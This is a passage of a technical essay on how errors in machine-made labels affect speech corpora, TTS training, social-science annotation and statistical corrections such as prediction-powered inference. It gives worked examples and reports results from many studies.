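Human-labelled data can misrepresent smaller languages and dialects too. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025), Lau, Chen and colleagues at Google audited Common Voice 17, FLEURS and VoxPopuli. They combined automatic measurements with reviews by native speakers of about 40 languages, who each checked 100 random samples per dataset. The technical problems included Zulu recordings in Common Voice that all came from one person, and Danish audio in FLEURS that was less than half speech because the speakers were too far from the microphone.

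Deeper problems came from unclear decisions about what to write. These problems were more common in languages without an established written standard or official support. The audit found none in VoxPopuli, which covers mostly well-supported European languages. In FLEURS, the text labelled as Egyptian Arabic was almost entirely Modern Standard Arabic. About 90% of the sentences labelled as Cantonese were in standard written Chinese, which is based largely on Mandarin, and none were clearly Cantonese.

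A recogniser trained on such pairs learns to translate while it transcribes. If the test set has the same fault, the WER will not reveal it. Lau and colleagues connect this problem to Whisper's unpredictable switching between Cantonese and standard written Chinese, and say that distillation can make it worse. They cite a rise in WER from 10.8% to 46.1% on Cantonese recordings from Common Voice, but those two figures alone don't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of using a smaller model.

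Unclear standards can also make a good recogniser score badly. Norwegian has two written forms, Bokmål and Nynorsk, which spell many common words differently. Lau and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on Bokmål. Its WER was 23.8% on FLEURS, which is mostly Bokmål, and 49.1% on Common Voice, which is mostly Nynorsk. Almost all the difference came from substitutions, and most were Bokmål spellings of the right words.

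The most extreme case was Taiwanese Southern Min in Common Voice. Only 48.3% of its 21 hours of audio, about ten hours, was speech. Nearly every prompt was a single word or short phrase written in both Chinese characters and Latin letters. The speakers apparently read each prompt only once, so the label contains everything twice. A recogniser trained on these labels would learn to write each word in both scripts, and one that correctly wrote it once would score badly.

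Lau and colleagues asked the contributors why they had done this. Most speakers of Taiwanese Southern Min cannot read or write it well, and those who are literate in it prefer different scripts. The contributors had included both so that everyone could take part.

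## SPARC and speech-synthesis corpora: checking one recogniser with another

A corpus builder without human transcripts can run two recognisers and keep only the recordings on which they agree, as AssemblyAI and Teke did. This works well if the recognisers make different mistakes, but it misses any mistake they both make.

### How SPARC selects transcripts

In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of this check to podcasts. They collected 1.5 million utterances from more than 12,500 speakers to test whether a transcript's words alone can reveal who is speaking. The two strongest language models judged whether two sets of utterances from different episodes came from the same person. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, they were wrong 25% to 29% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

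The researchers first removed noisy recordings and background music. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen-2.5B then transcribed each remaining segment. If a and b are the two transcripts, and w(a, b) is the WER of a with b as the reference, the segment stays when

max(w(a, b), w(b, a)) ≤ 0.1

Turning one transcript into the other takes the same number of edits in either direction, so the two WERs differ only in the denominator, which is the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose Whisper's transcript has 20 words and Canary-Qwen's is the same but with two words missing. The WER is 2/20, or 10%, with Whisper's transcript as the reference and 2/18, or 11%, with Canary-Qwen's, so the filter removes the segment.

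Canary-Qwen's text becomes the final transcript, even where the recognisers disagree on a word. A 20-word segment can pass with two such disagreements, and Canary-Qwen may have transcribed both words incorrectly.

The filter may also remove some of the most distinctive speech. NVIDIA's model card, *canary-qwen-2.5b* (2025), says that extra training on meetings made the model more likely to write out a speaker's repetitions. Whisper often leaves them out. If it does so here, the filter will remove more segments from people who repeat themselves a lot, even though SPARC is meant partly to study such habits.

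### What agreement is worth

Suppose two recognisers each get 10% of words wrong. (Canary-Qwen's WER on GigaSpeech, which includes podcasts, is 9.4%.) If both write the right word in a share r of cases and the same wrong word in a share c, the proportion of agreed words that are wrong is

c / (c + r)

If each recogniser is right on 90% of words and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of words and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. When both are wrong, they usually give different words. If they give the same wrong word in one of every twenty such cases, then c, the share of all words on which they make the same error, is 0.05%.

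If the recognisers share half of their errors, writing the same wrong word each time, then c is 5%. Each recogniser also makes its own errors on a separate 5% of words, which leaves 85% that both get right.

| Errors | Both right | Same wrong word | Agreed words that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Half shared | 85% | 5% | 5.6% |

If two recognisers make errors independently, their agreement on a word is strong evidence that the word is right. But if they share half their errors, keeping only the words they agree on lowers the error rate from 10% to only 5.6%.

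The agreement rate doesn't show whether two recognisers share errors or make them independently. The pair that shares errors agrees on 90% of words, more than the independent pair. But another pair with independent errors, each wrong on about 5% of words, would also agree on 90%, and almost none of the agreed words would be wrong.

Errors can also overlap because some words are hard for every recogniser, but this lets few errors through if the recognisers rarely choose the same wrong word. Suppose two recognisers each get 2% of easy words and 18% of hard words wrong, with equal numbers of easy and hard words. Both are then wrong on 1.64% of words, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If they choose the same wrong word in one of every twenty such cases, only 0.10% of the words they agree on are wrong. The problem is more serious when recognisers often choose the same wrong word,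 which may happen because it sounds similar to the right one and is more common, or because they learned from the same labels.

### Canary-Qwen's training data

About 80% of Canary-Qwen's training hours have transcripts from Whisper large-v3, the same model that SPARC uses to check Canary-Qwen. The model card lists 234,500 hours of English speech, including 109,500 from YouTube-Commons and 77,000 from YODAS, both taken from Granary. The card does not give the source of the transcripts, but Koluguri and colleagues had transcribed both collections with Whisper large-v3.

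Whisper's share of the data the model processed in training was somewhat smaller, because NVIDIA repeated one collection of meetings until it made up about 15% of the total. If NVIDIA used the other data in proportion to its size, Whisper labelled about two thirds of the total.

The two recognisers have a common source of labels, but that doesn't show how many errors they share. Canary-Qwen has a different design from Whisper and did not start from its parameters. By the counting argument, Canary-Qwen should have averaged out many of Whisper's random errors and kept more of the systematic ones, which comparing the two models' transcripts cannot reveal. To measure the overlap, researchers could run both models on podcasts with human transcripts and count how often they write the same wrong word. Until then, both the 5.6% and the 0.06% are only illustrations.

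### Transcripts for synthetic voices

Text-to-speech (TTS) models train on the same kind of data as speech recognisers, but the transcript is the input and the recording is the target output. A wrong transcript therefore trains the model towards a wrong pronunciation. If the speaker says "keys" and the transcript has "cheese", the model is pushed towards pronouncing "cheese" as "keys".

The counting argument now applies to all recordings whose transcripts contain the same word. Most recordings labelled "cheese" probably contain that word, so a few errors should do little harm. A rare word is at greater risk if a recogniser often writes it in place of a common one. A transcript that omits spoken words trains the model to say things that are not in the text, while a transcript with invented words trains it to skip text.

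Much of the open data for speech-synthesis models has machine-made transcripts. *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two open models, F5-TTS and MaskGCT, were each trained on about 100,000 hours of the Emilia corpus. *WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) lists Emilia among the corpora with automatically generated transcripts.

Kim and colleagues combined Emilia with ten other sources into a pool of 615,000 hours of English. More than half came from YouTube-Commons, which they transcribed with Whisper large-v3. They then ran Whisper small over the whole pool and calculated the word error rate between its output and the existing transcripts. The rate averaged 3% for SPGISpeech (a collection of financial calls), 18% for Emilia and 30% for YouTube-Commons.

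The 30% is hard to interpret because Whisper small is the weaker of the two models, so many of the differences are probably its own errors. The comparison also misses any error that both versions of Whisper make. It can find transcripts that have little to do with the audio, but it is unreliable for checking individual words.

Kim and colleagues trained small voice models on differently filtered versions of the pool, each for the same number of steps. The table shows the WER of the synthetic speech on four tests. The combined filter also uses sound quality and the proportion of each clip that contains speech.

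| Clips removed | Seed-TTS-Eval | CV3-EN | CV3-Hard-EN | Raon-OpenTTS-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19% | 4.73% | 8.53% | 4.30% |
| Worst 15% by transcript match | 1.99% | 4.47% | 8.20% | 3.66% |
| Worst 50% by transcript match | 2.20% | 5.17% | 9.88% | 4.96% |
| Worst 15% by combined filter | 2.00% | 4.25% | 8.14% | 4.46% |

Removing the 15% of clips with the poorest match, those with a WER above 35%, helped on every test. Removing half the clips was no better than removing none on one test and worse on the other three. Kim and colleagues suggest that moderate filtering keeps enough variety in the data. They chose the combined filter, which left 510,000 hours. It had the best average rank when they also counted sound quality and similarity to the original speaker.

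The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026), by the SII-OpenMOSS Team, describes a more limited use of a second recogniser. The team transcribes a corpus of millions of hours of audio with its own recogniser. A language model discards transcripts with repeated or cut-off sentences and tidies the format of the rest without changing the recognised words. Whisper large-v3 then identifies the language of the audio, which must match the language of the text. A final check removes transcripts with an implausible number of characters per second. No step compares the words with a second transcript, so a transcript with "cheese" in place of "keys" could pass every check.

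### Machine-made test references

The usual test of a voice model can hide the same errors. A recogniser transcribes the synthetic speech, and a program compares the transcript with the model's input text. Suppose the model has learned from Whisper's mistakes to say "keys" when the text has "cheese". If Whisper also transcribes the synthetic "keys" as "cheese", the transcript matches the text and the test counts the wrong pronunciation as correct.

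Whisper large-v3 is the recogniser for the English part of Seed-TTS-Eval. Its word error rate is 2.14% on recordings of real people, 1.78% on speech from the larger Raon-OpenTTS model and 1.46% on speech from Qwen3-TTS. The synthetic speech may have less background noise and fewer pronunciations that Whisper transcribes poorly, so its lower error rates need not mean that it is clearer to a human listener. Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate the voices for naturalness and similarity to the original speaker, but these ratings do not directly check whether the words are correct.

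Kim and colleagues also used Whisper to select some of the test material. Many transcripts in one set of meeting recordings were wrong or misaligned, so they kept only the clips on which Whisper's WER was zero. This removes bad transcripts, but it also removes every clip where the human transcript was right and Whisper was wrong.

In speech recognition, machine-made references can make a worse recogniser score better than a perfect one. Suppose Whisper's transcripts are used as the references for a test, and 5% of their words are wrong. A student model that makes exactly the same errors will have a measured WER of 0%, while a perfect recogniser will have a WER of about 5%. Adding more recordings to the test does not help, because their references would also come from Whisper.

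### Merging several recognisers

Disagreements between recognisers can help to correct a transcript as well as to decide whether to keep it. In *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) combined Whisper large-v3, NVIDIA's Parakeet and a smaller recogniser they had trained mainly on call-centre conversations.

Their simplest method is a vote among three recognisers, ranked from lowest to highest average disagreement. When the top two differ on a word, the third breaks the tie. If all three differ, the method keeps the top-ranked recogniser's word.

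In the other two methods, a language model writes the final transcript. It receives the recognisers' text with every disagreement marked, for example "two", "too" and "too" as the three versions of one word. One model receives only this text, and the other also receives the audio. The researchers trained both on 289 hours of calls with human transcripts. The table shows the WER of the resulting labels.

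| Recordings | Best single recogniser | Voting | Text model | Model with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training calls | 14.5% | 14.4% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Medical call centre | 12.0% | 12.9% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| GigaSpeech | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Harder audiobooks | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Voting was worse than the best single recogniser on eight of the eleven test sets, because two wrong recognisers can outvote one that is right. The model with audio beat the best recogniser on all nine sets other than audiobooks. Parakeet had trained on the same audiobook collection, so it was hard to beat there.

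Prakash and colleagues then trained new recognisers on the labelled calls. On four sets of test calls, training on labels from the model with audio gave WERs of 8.0% to 10.9%, which were 1.3 to 1.6 points lower than with labels from voting and 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than with human transcripts. The advantage over human transcripts may come partly from the extra 289 hours, because adding those hours to the comparison models' training data lowered their WERs by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

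The method is weak at catching errors that all three recognisers share, because the input marks only the places where they disagree. The model that receives audio could still correct an unmarked word, but its training concentrated on disagreements. Counting its corrections to marked and unmarked words separately would show how often it corrects a shared error.

### Human spot checks

Asonitis and colleagues keep most recogniser errors out of their labels by using recognisers only to find matching passages in human-written transcripts. Their corpus has 65,000 hours of speech in 76 languages, mainly from parliaments and broadcasters that publish such transcripts. A recogniser transcribes each short segment, and a program searches the official transcript for the passage that matches best. If the character error rate (CER) between the two is below 30%, the human-written passage becomes the label.

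A weak recogniser can still cause the program to reject good labels. In Burmese, the first search matched 287 hours. Asonitis and colleagues then trained the recogniser further on those hours and searched the same recordings and transcripts again, this time matching 865 hours. Two thirds of the speech that passed the second search had therefore failed the first because of the recogniser.

To check the result, Asonitis and colleagues recruited two native or fluent speakers for each of 28 combinations of country and language. Each person listened to about ten clips and judged whether the transcript was correct, partly related to the audio or completely different. They made 556 judgments on 278 clips. Listeners rated the transcript correct in 88.9% of these judgments and completely different in only nine (1.6%). The two listeners agreed on 91.0% of clips.

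These judgments are stronger evidence than agreement between recognisers because the human listeners did not learn from Whisper's labels. They also required little listening, since the clips lasted at most 15 seconds each and total less than 70 minutes. But "partly related" could mean one wrong word or many, so the 88.9% can't be converted into a WER. Each combination also contributed about the same number of clips regardless of how many hours it had, and most of the languages with little data were missing because the researchers could not find listeners for them.

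A small sample will also miss rare errors. If an error occurs in a share q of all clips, the probability that a random sample of n clips contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A sample of 278 clips has a 94% chance of including at least one example of an error that affects one clip in a hundred. For the false "Matheus Aaron", which was in about one transcript in 13,000, the chance would be 2%. The ten clips from a single language would have about a one-in-three chance of missing an error that affects a tenth of that language's clips.

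Small samples can reveal large differences in quality between labels. Tsaprazlis and colleagues had three people check 50 recordings for each of SPARC's machine-made speaker labels. The labels matched the majority judgment for 98% of recordings on sex, 88% on accent and 64% on age. A checked sample can also help correct statistics calculated from the unchecked labels.

### Provenance records

A "quality" column in a dataset might contain human judgments, recogniser scores or both. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) argues that the meaning of such a value depends on who or what produced it and how the items to check were chosen. The paper audits part of a private collection of synthetic Japanese speech about handing over care between staff, covering 113 clips, or 1.55 hours.

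People wrote the scenarios for the speech, and models then produced the notes, fact checklists, spoken Japanese and audio. The developers also deliberately introduced omissions and false statements into some of the notes. The audit keeps each kind of quality signal separate.

| Signal | Source | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency alert | A recogniser | A warning about a possible mismatch, with no known accuracy |
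| Planted-error key | The developers | A record of an error they intended to add |
| Realism label | One person per clip, for 75 clips | A view of how natural the speech and audio are |
| Correction | One person per note, for 12 notes | Examples of possible errors in the notes |

Mixing these signals would be misleading. The reviewers changed eight of the 12 notes, but the 12 were not a representative sample, so that rate can't be applied to all notes. A clip with a natural voice may have a wrong note. A recogniser's alert doesn't prove that a clip is bad, so the developers kept such clips in the training data.

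The audit also found that the names of some generating models could refer to different versions over time, and that the instructions for one automatic check had no version number. Individual clips had no record of which speech software or code had produced them. If the developers later discovered that one version of the speech software mispronounced a medicine's name, they could not reliably find all the clips it had made.

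Chang and Zhu recommend recording the source, the exact version of every model and program, the instructions, and which filters each item passed or failed. For a SPARC transcript, the record would name both recognisers, give the WER between them and state that the words came from Canary-Qwen. It would also need to link to the recognisers' training data. Canary-Qwen's model card names Granary but not the recogniser that transcribed it, so a user has to look up how NVIDIA made Granary to learn that Whisper supplied most of Canary-Qwen's labels.

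## Language models as annotators: wrong labels and wrong conclusions

Language models also label written text, often for research. A social scientist might have a model mark the hostile posts in a large collection and then compare two political parties. The researcher uses these labels to compute a statistical estimate rather than to train a student model, but the harm from labeling errors still depends on whether they are random or systematic.

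### How often machine labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies. The tasks included identifying the topic of a survey answer, the ideology of a news article and hate speech in social media posts. The researchers used several prompts for each task and collected 13 million labels. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

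They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Each test compared how often a label appeared in two groups of texts, once with human labels and once with machine labels. A difference counted as an effect if it was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in under 5% of cases.

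Machine labels could produce an effect where the human labels showed none, miss an effect that the human labels showed, or reverse its direction. Baumann and colleagues combined the rates of these errors into one risk:

risk = (false effects + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The rate of false effects is calculated only from hypotheses that show no effect in the human labels, and the other two rates only from hypotheses that do show one. The risk is therefore the share of wrong conclusions to expect if half of all hypotheses have an effect, not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that led to wrong conclusions.

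| Labels from | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Better models missed and reversed fewer effects than weaker ones, but they produced about as many false effects. GPT-4o's rate of false effects was slightly higher than the smallest Llama model's. Random labels produced far fewer false effects, because they differ between two groups only by chance. This suggests that the language models often made more errors in one group of texts than in the other.

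When the human labels gave a result just short of significance, the machine labels gave a significant one almost 70% of the time. A second team of human annotators would presumably change some of these results too. But Baumann and colleagues also found wrong conclusions far from the threshold, and their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They had also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than in practice.

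High accuracy on a task gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of items in a class that a model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. Some labels in one task had an F1 score of 93% and a risk of 50%, while an F1 score of 96% in another task came with a risk of 16%. Accuracy, task, model, prompt and distance from the significance threshold together explained only 15% of the variation in errors.

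A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, a false effect was possible for 70% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

Human labels helped more than better models did. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate of false effects was about 10%. Adding machine labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30% and 38%. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. However, these samples came from the same human labels that served as the answer key, so the human annotators' mistakes were never counted as errors. The samples could also make up as much as 70% of a dataset.

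### Why accurate labels can bias an estimate

Suppose a share p of a party's posts is hostile. A model finds a share s of the hostile posts and wrongly marks a share f of the others. The share it reports is

reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If s and f differ between two parties, the model's labels can show a difference between the parties that doesn't exist. Suppose we have 1,000 posts from each party, 100 of them hostile. The model labels no other posts as hostile, but it finds 95 of the hostile posts from one party and only 60 from the other, perhaps because the second party's supporters use more sarcasm. The measured shares are 9.5% and 6.0%. With 45 errors in 2,000 posts, the model is almost 98% accurate, yet a standard test finds a significant difference (p ≈ 0.003). Labelling more posts would only make the false result look more certain.

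Models miss some kinds of text far more often than others. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), several language models labelled Bengali social media posts. On average, they missed 80% of the posts that people had marked as hateful and 75% of those marked as sarcastic, usually choosing a default label such as "no" or "neutral". The sample contained only 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic posts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

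Random errors have a more predictable effect. If a model gives the wrong one of two labels with probability e in both groups, the formula gives a reported difference of (1 − 2e) times the true one. When e is 15%, the reported difference is 70% of the true one.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated both kinds of error. They created 10,000 imaginary patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a bad reaction, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model. Three simulated annotators then labelled the records.

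| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth, but only by a small margin. The two accurate ones had almost the same score, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

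Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. Human graders' scores of the children's essays gave an estimated effect of 0.44 on writing about social studies. When eight language models scored the same essays, the estimate ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The benefit was significant with every model's scores, so the main conclusion held, but the estimated size of the benefit depended heavily on the model. The scores that correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. Random noise in the scores might explain why all eight estimates were lower, since it makes a standardised effect look smaller.

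### Correcting an average with a checked sample

A researcher can measure a model's bias on a small sample that people have also labelled, then subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, it matches the "difference estimator" long used in survey statistics:

corrected estimate = machine average for all items − (machine average in the sample − human average in the sample)

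Suppose a language model marks 12% of a large collection of posts as hostile. In a random sample, the model marks 13% and people mark 9%. The model's estimated bias is four percentage points, so

corrected estimate = 12% − (13% − 9%) = 8%

The result is lower than the 9% that people marked because the correction allows for a difference between the sample and the whole collection. The model marked 13% of posts in the sample and 12% in the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of hostile posts.

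The method works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the sample is random and comes from the same kind of data as the rest, and the human labels are correct. The model must also be independent of the sample, so a researcher shouldn't adjust the prompt until it works well on the sampled posts and then use those posts to measure the bias.

The uncertainty depends on how closely the two sets of labels match. With n checked items and N items in total, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

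corrected estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (machine − human) / n + variance of machine / N)

Suppose people check 1,000 of 100,000 posts and mark 90 as hostile, while the model marks 130 of the same 1,000. If 80 posts are in both groups, the corrected estimate is 8%, with an interval of ±1.5 percentage points, compared with ±1.8 for the human labels alone. If only 60 posts are in both, the estimate is the same but the interval widens to ±2.0, so the researcher would have done better to ignore the machine labels.

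*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adjusting how much the machine labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula with a weight λ:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (machine average for all items − machine average in the sample)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, it applies the full correction above. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and a suitable one gives a variance no larger than that of the estimate from human labels alone. The table shows the example with different values of λ.

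| Posts marked by both | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.0% ± 1.8 | 8.6% ± 1.3 | 8.0% ± 1.5 |
| 60 | 9.0% ± 1.8 | 8.6% ± 1.5 | 8.0% ± 2.0 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that if machine labels carry no information, a study that uses them needs as many human labels as one that doesn't, even with a well-chosen weight on the machine labels.

### Design-based supervised learning

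Researchers often want to check some items more often than others, for example those on which the model is unsure. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) allow for this with a method called design-based supervised learning (DSL). It replaces each item's label with

ỹ = g + (R / π) × (y − g)

Here y is the human label, and g is a prediction of y based on the machine label and other information about the item. R is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher chose to check it.

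Suppose 1,000 documents all have a prediction of 0.1, but 200 of them are really positive. A person checks ten at random, so π is 0.01, and finds two positives. Each of those gets the value 0.1 + 100 × 0.9 = 90.1, and each of the eight checked negatives gets 0.1 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.9. The other 990 documents keep the value 0.1. The total is

2 × 90.1 − 8 × 9.9 + 990 × 0.1 = 200

Dividing by 1,000 gives 20%, the true share, even though the predictions were wrong by half. A sample with one or three positives would have given 10% or 30%, so the estimate is right on average but not in every sample.

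The method requires the researcher to know π for every item, and π must never be zero. If people check only the labels that look doubtful, the sample misses the model's confident mistakes. Most corpus builders' informal spot checks would not meet this requirement.

Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning (DSL) on 18 datasets. In one of them, a language model labelled misinformation with 78% accuracy. Confidence intervals based only on its labels contained the true share of misinformation 0.6% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. With DSL and 100 human labels, the intervals contained it 96% of the time. The typical error with DSL was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. In some harder tasks, adding the machine labels improved the estimates almost not at all.

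Baumann and colleagues were less encouraged by such corrections. A related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced the rate of false effects to about 5% with 100 human labels. But correction also raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and machine labels. With 1,000 human labels, using only the human labels gave the best balance of errors. These results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees reliable intervals in large samples but not narrow intervals in small ones. Estimating the correction probably adds some noise when there are few human labels.

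The human labels can also be wrong. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) apply the correction twice. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the machine's. In their experiments, when the annotators' labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

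### Training classifiers on the labels

These methods correct an estimate but don't repair individual labels. A value of 90.1 or −9.9 helps when calculating a total but is meaningless as a document's label. A developer training a classifier still has to use the machine's labels with their errors.

Training classifiers on machine labels has had mixed results. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compares four classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels with the same classifiers trained on 1,497 machine labels. Human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher. Using all 11,451 machine labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and the machine labelling cost less than 70 cents in total.

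*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and machine labels for training classifiers to detect hate speech in TikTok comments. With 3,800 labels of each kind, labels from a GPT model worked as well as human labels or slightly better. Labels from a Qwen model did slightly worse. With about 25,000 GPT labels, which cost a tenth as much as the human labels, three of four classifiers scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than those trained on the human labels.

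Extra data can average out random errors, but F1 scores don't show whether the remaining errors fall mainly on one group of speakers. A classifier could therefore match the F1 score of one trained on human labels and still give biased results when a researcher uses it to compare groups.

### Captions built on transcripts

Language models can also work from machine-made transcripts, as they did in Granary. In an early example, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a language model trained on news articles to punctuate the automatic captions of six million YouTube videos. They then split the videos into 180 million segments, each with one image and 32 tokens of text, to train their model, *MERLOT*.

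MERLOT learned to match images with the words spoken at the time and to fill in hidden words. If a caption has "cheese" while the video shows keys, training links that image with the wrong word. Even correct captions often fit the picture poorly because people talk about things that aren't on the screen, so Zellers and colleagues gave the model a longer stretch of the transcript. MERLOT achieved the best results of its time on 12 video question-answering datasets, so the captions were useful despite their errors.

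*ATCCaps*, by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), contains 203 hours of radio messages between pilots and air traffic controllers. A call sign, such as "Lufthansa eight five heavy", identifies the aircraft each message concerns. The training and validation data come from recordings with machine-made transcripts, while the test data have human ones.

The developers kept a machine-transcribed message only if it lasted at least a second, had sufficiently low noise and contained a valid call sign. To check the call sign, they compared the transcript with a list of aircraft near the recording site, compiled from the position signals that aircraft broadcast. Only about 4% of the roughly 5,000 hours passed all the filters.

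This check has an advantage over comparing two recognisers, because the list of aircraft doesn't come from the audio. A wrong call sign is unlikely to match a nearby aircraft by chance. The recogniser could still confuse two aircraft on the list, and the check doesn't cover the rest of the message. If a controller says "descend flight level one hundred" and the transcript has "one one zero", the transcript still passes.

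The language model DeepSeek then wrote extra captions from the transcript and call sign, without access to the audio, which raised the number of training captions from 266,000 to 640,000. In the enlarged set, 71% of captions mention the call sign and 52% preserve the numbers, compared with 100% for both in the original set. If the 71% includes the original captions, only about half of the new ones mention the call sign.

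Leaving out a number is less serious than getting it wrong. In a manual check of 25 captions, 92% were faithful to the transcript, but the check could not find errors in the transcript itself. Li, Song and colleagues recommend using the transcripts and call-sign labels, not the captions, for safety-critical recognition.

They also trained a model to match audio with text, with and without the new captions. The captions raised its accuracy in matching messages to call signs from 88.5% to 89.1%. But the model was usually better at finding the right text for a recording, or the right recording for a text, when it was trained without them. The results on a second collection were mixed. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong captions, because the new captions also differ from the old ones in style and number.

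### Errors in machine-written captions

Models that caption sounds directly also make many mistakes. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) measured how often three audio-language models described sounds that weren't in recordings from AudioCaps, a standard collection. The rates were 20% for Step-Audio 2 mini, 24% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 41% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

Such captions are already training data. *LAION-BVD* (2026) used Audio Flamingo 3 to caption the audio in a dataset with 13 million hours of video. A manual check of 134 clips found ten cases of wrong sound events, five of wrong speech content, four of wrong music descriptions and one of a wrong speaker description. The paper concludes that most of the captions were faithful.

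A small share of faulty captions might matter for some uses and not for others. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a model trained on machine-written captions was better at finding videos from a description than one trained on user-written captions, but worse at classifying them. The developers suspected that the cause was repeated phrases, which they found in about 3% of the video captions, and had a language model rewrite the text. The two sets of captions differed in many other ways, so the repetition may not have been the cause.

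*Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) uses a more controlled design, with 100,000 training examples for a model that answers questions about images. The researchers had GPT-4o replace a chosen share of the correct responses with wrong ones, then trained the model and tested it on 11 datasets. Because the images and questions stay the same, differences between training runs should come mainly from the wrong responses. But GPT-4o wrote a separate error for each altered example, whereas a captioning model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the counting argument suggests that repeated mistakes would be more harmful.

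*Bagpiper* (2026) measures how caption errors affect the answers of an audio-language model, also called Bagpiper. The model writes a detailed caption of a recording and then uses the caption to answer questions. It answered 72.4% of 333 questions about speech correctly. When a language model corrected the captions using transcripts from Qwen3-ASR, accuracy rose to 73.0%, a gain of two questions. Errors in the transcribed words therefore seem to have mattered little for these questions, though any mistakes that Qwen3-ASR shared with Bagpiper would have remained. The experiment changed the captions only when the model was answering, so it doesn't show how training on wrong captions affects a model.

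*Symbal* (2026) provides material for testing that with images. It describes a method for finding recurring caption errors tied to a particular visual feature, such as always naming the same wrong breed when a dog is on a beach. Its benchmark has 1.7 million image-caption pairs in 420 datasets, with the recurring errors marked. Researchers could train one model on one of these datasets and another on a corrected copy, then count how often each model makes the marked error on new images.
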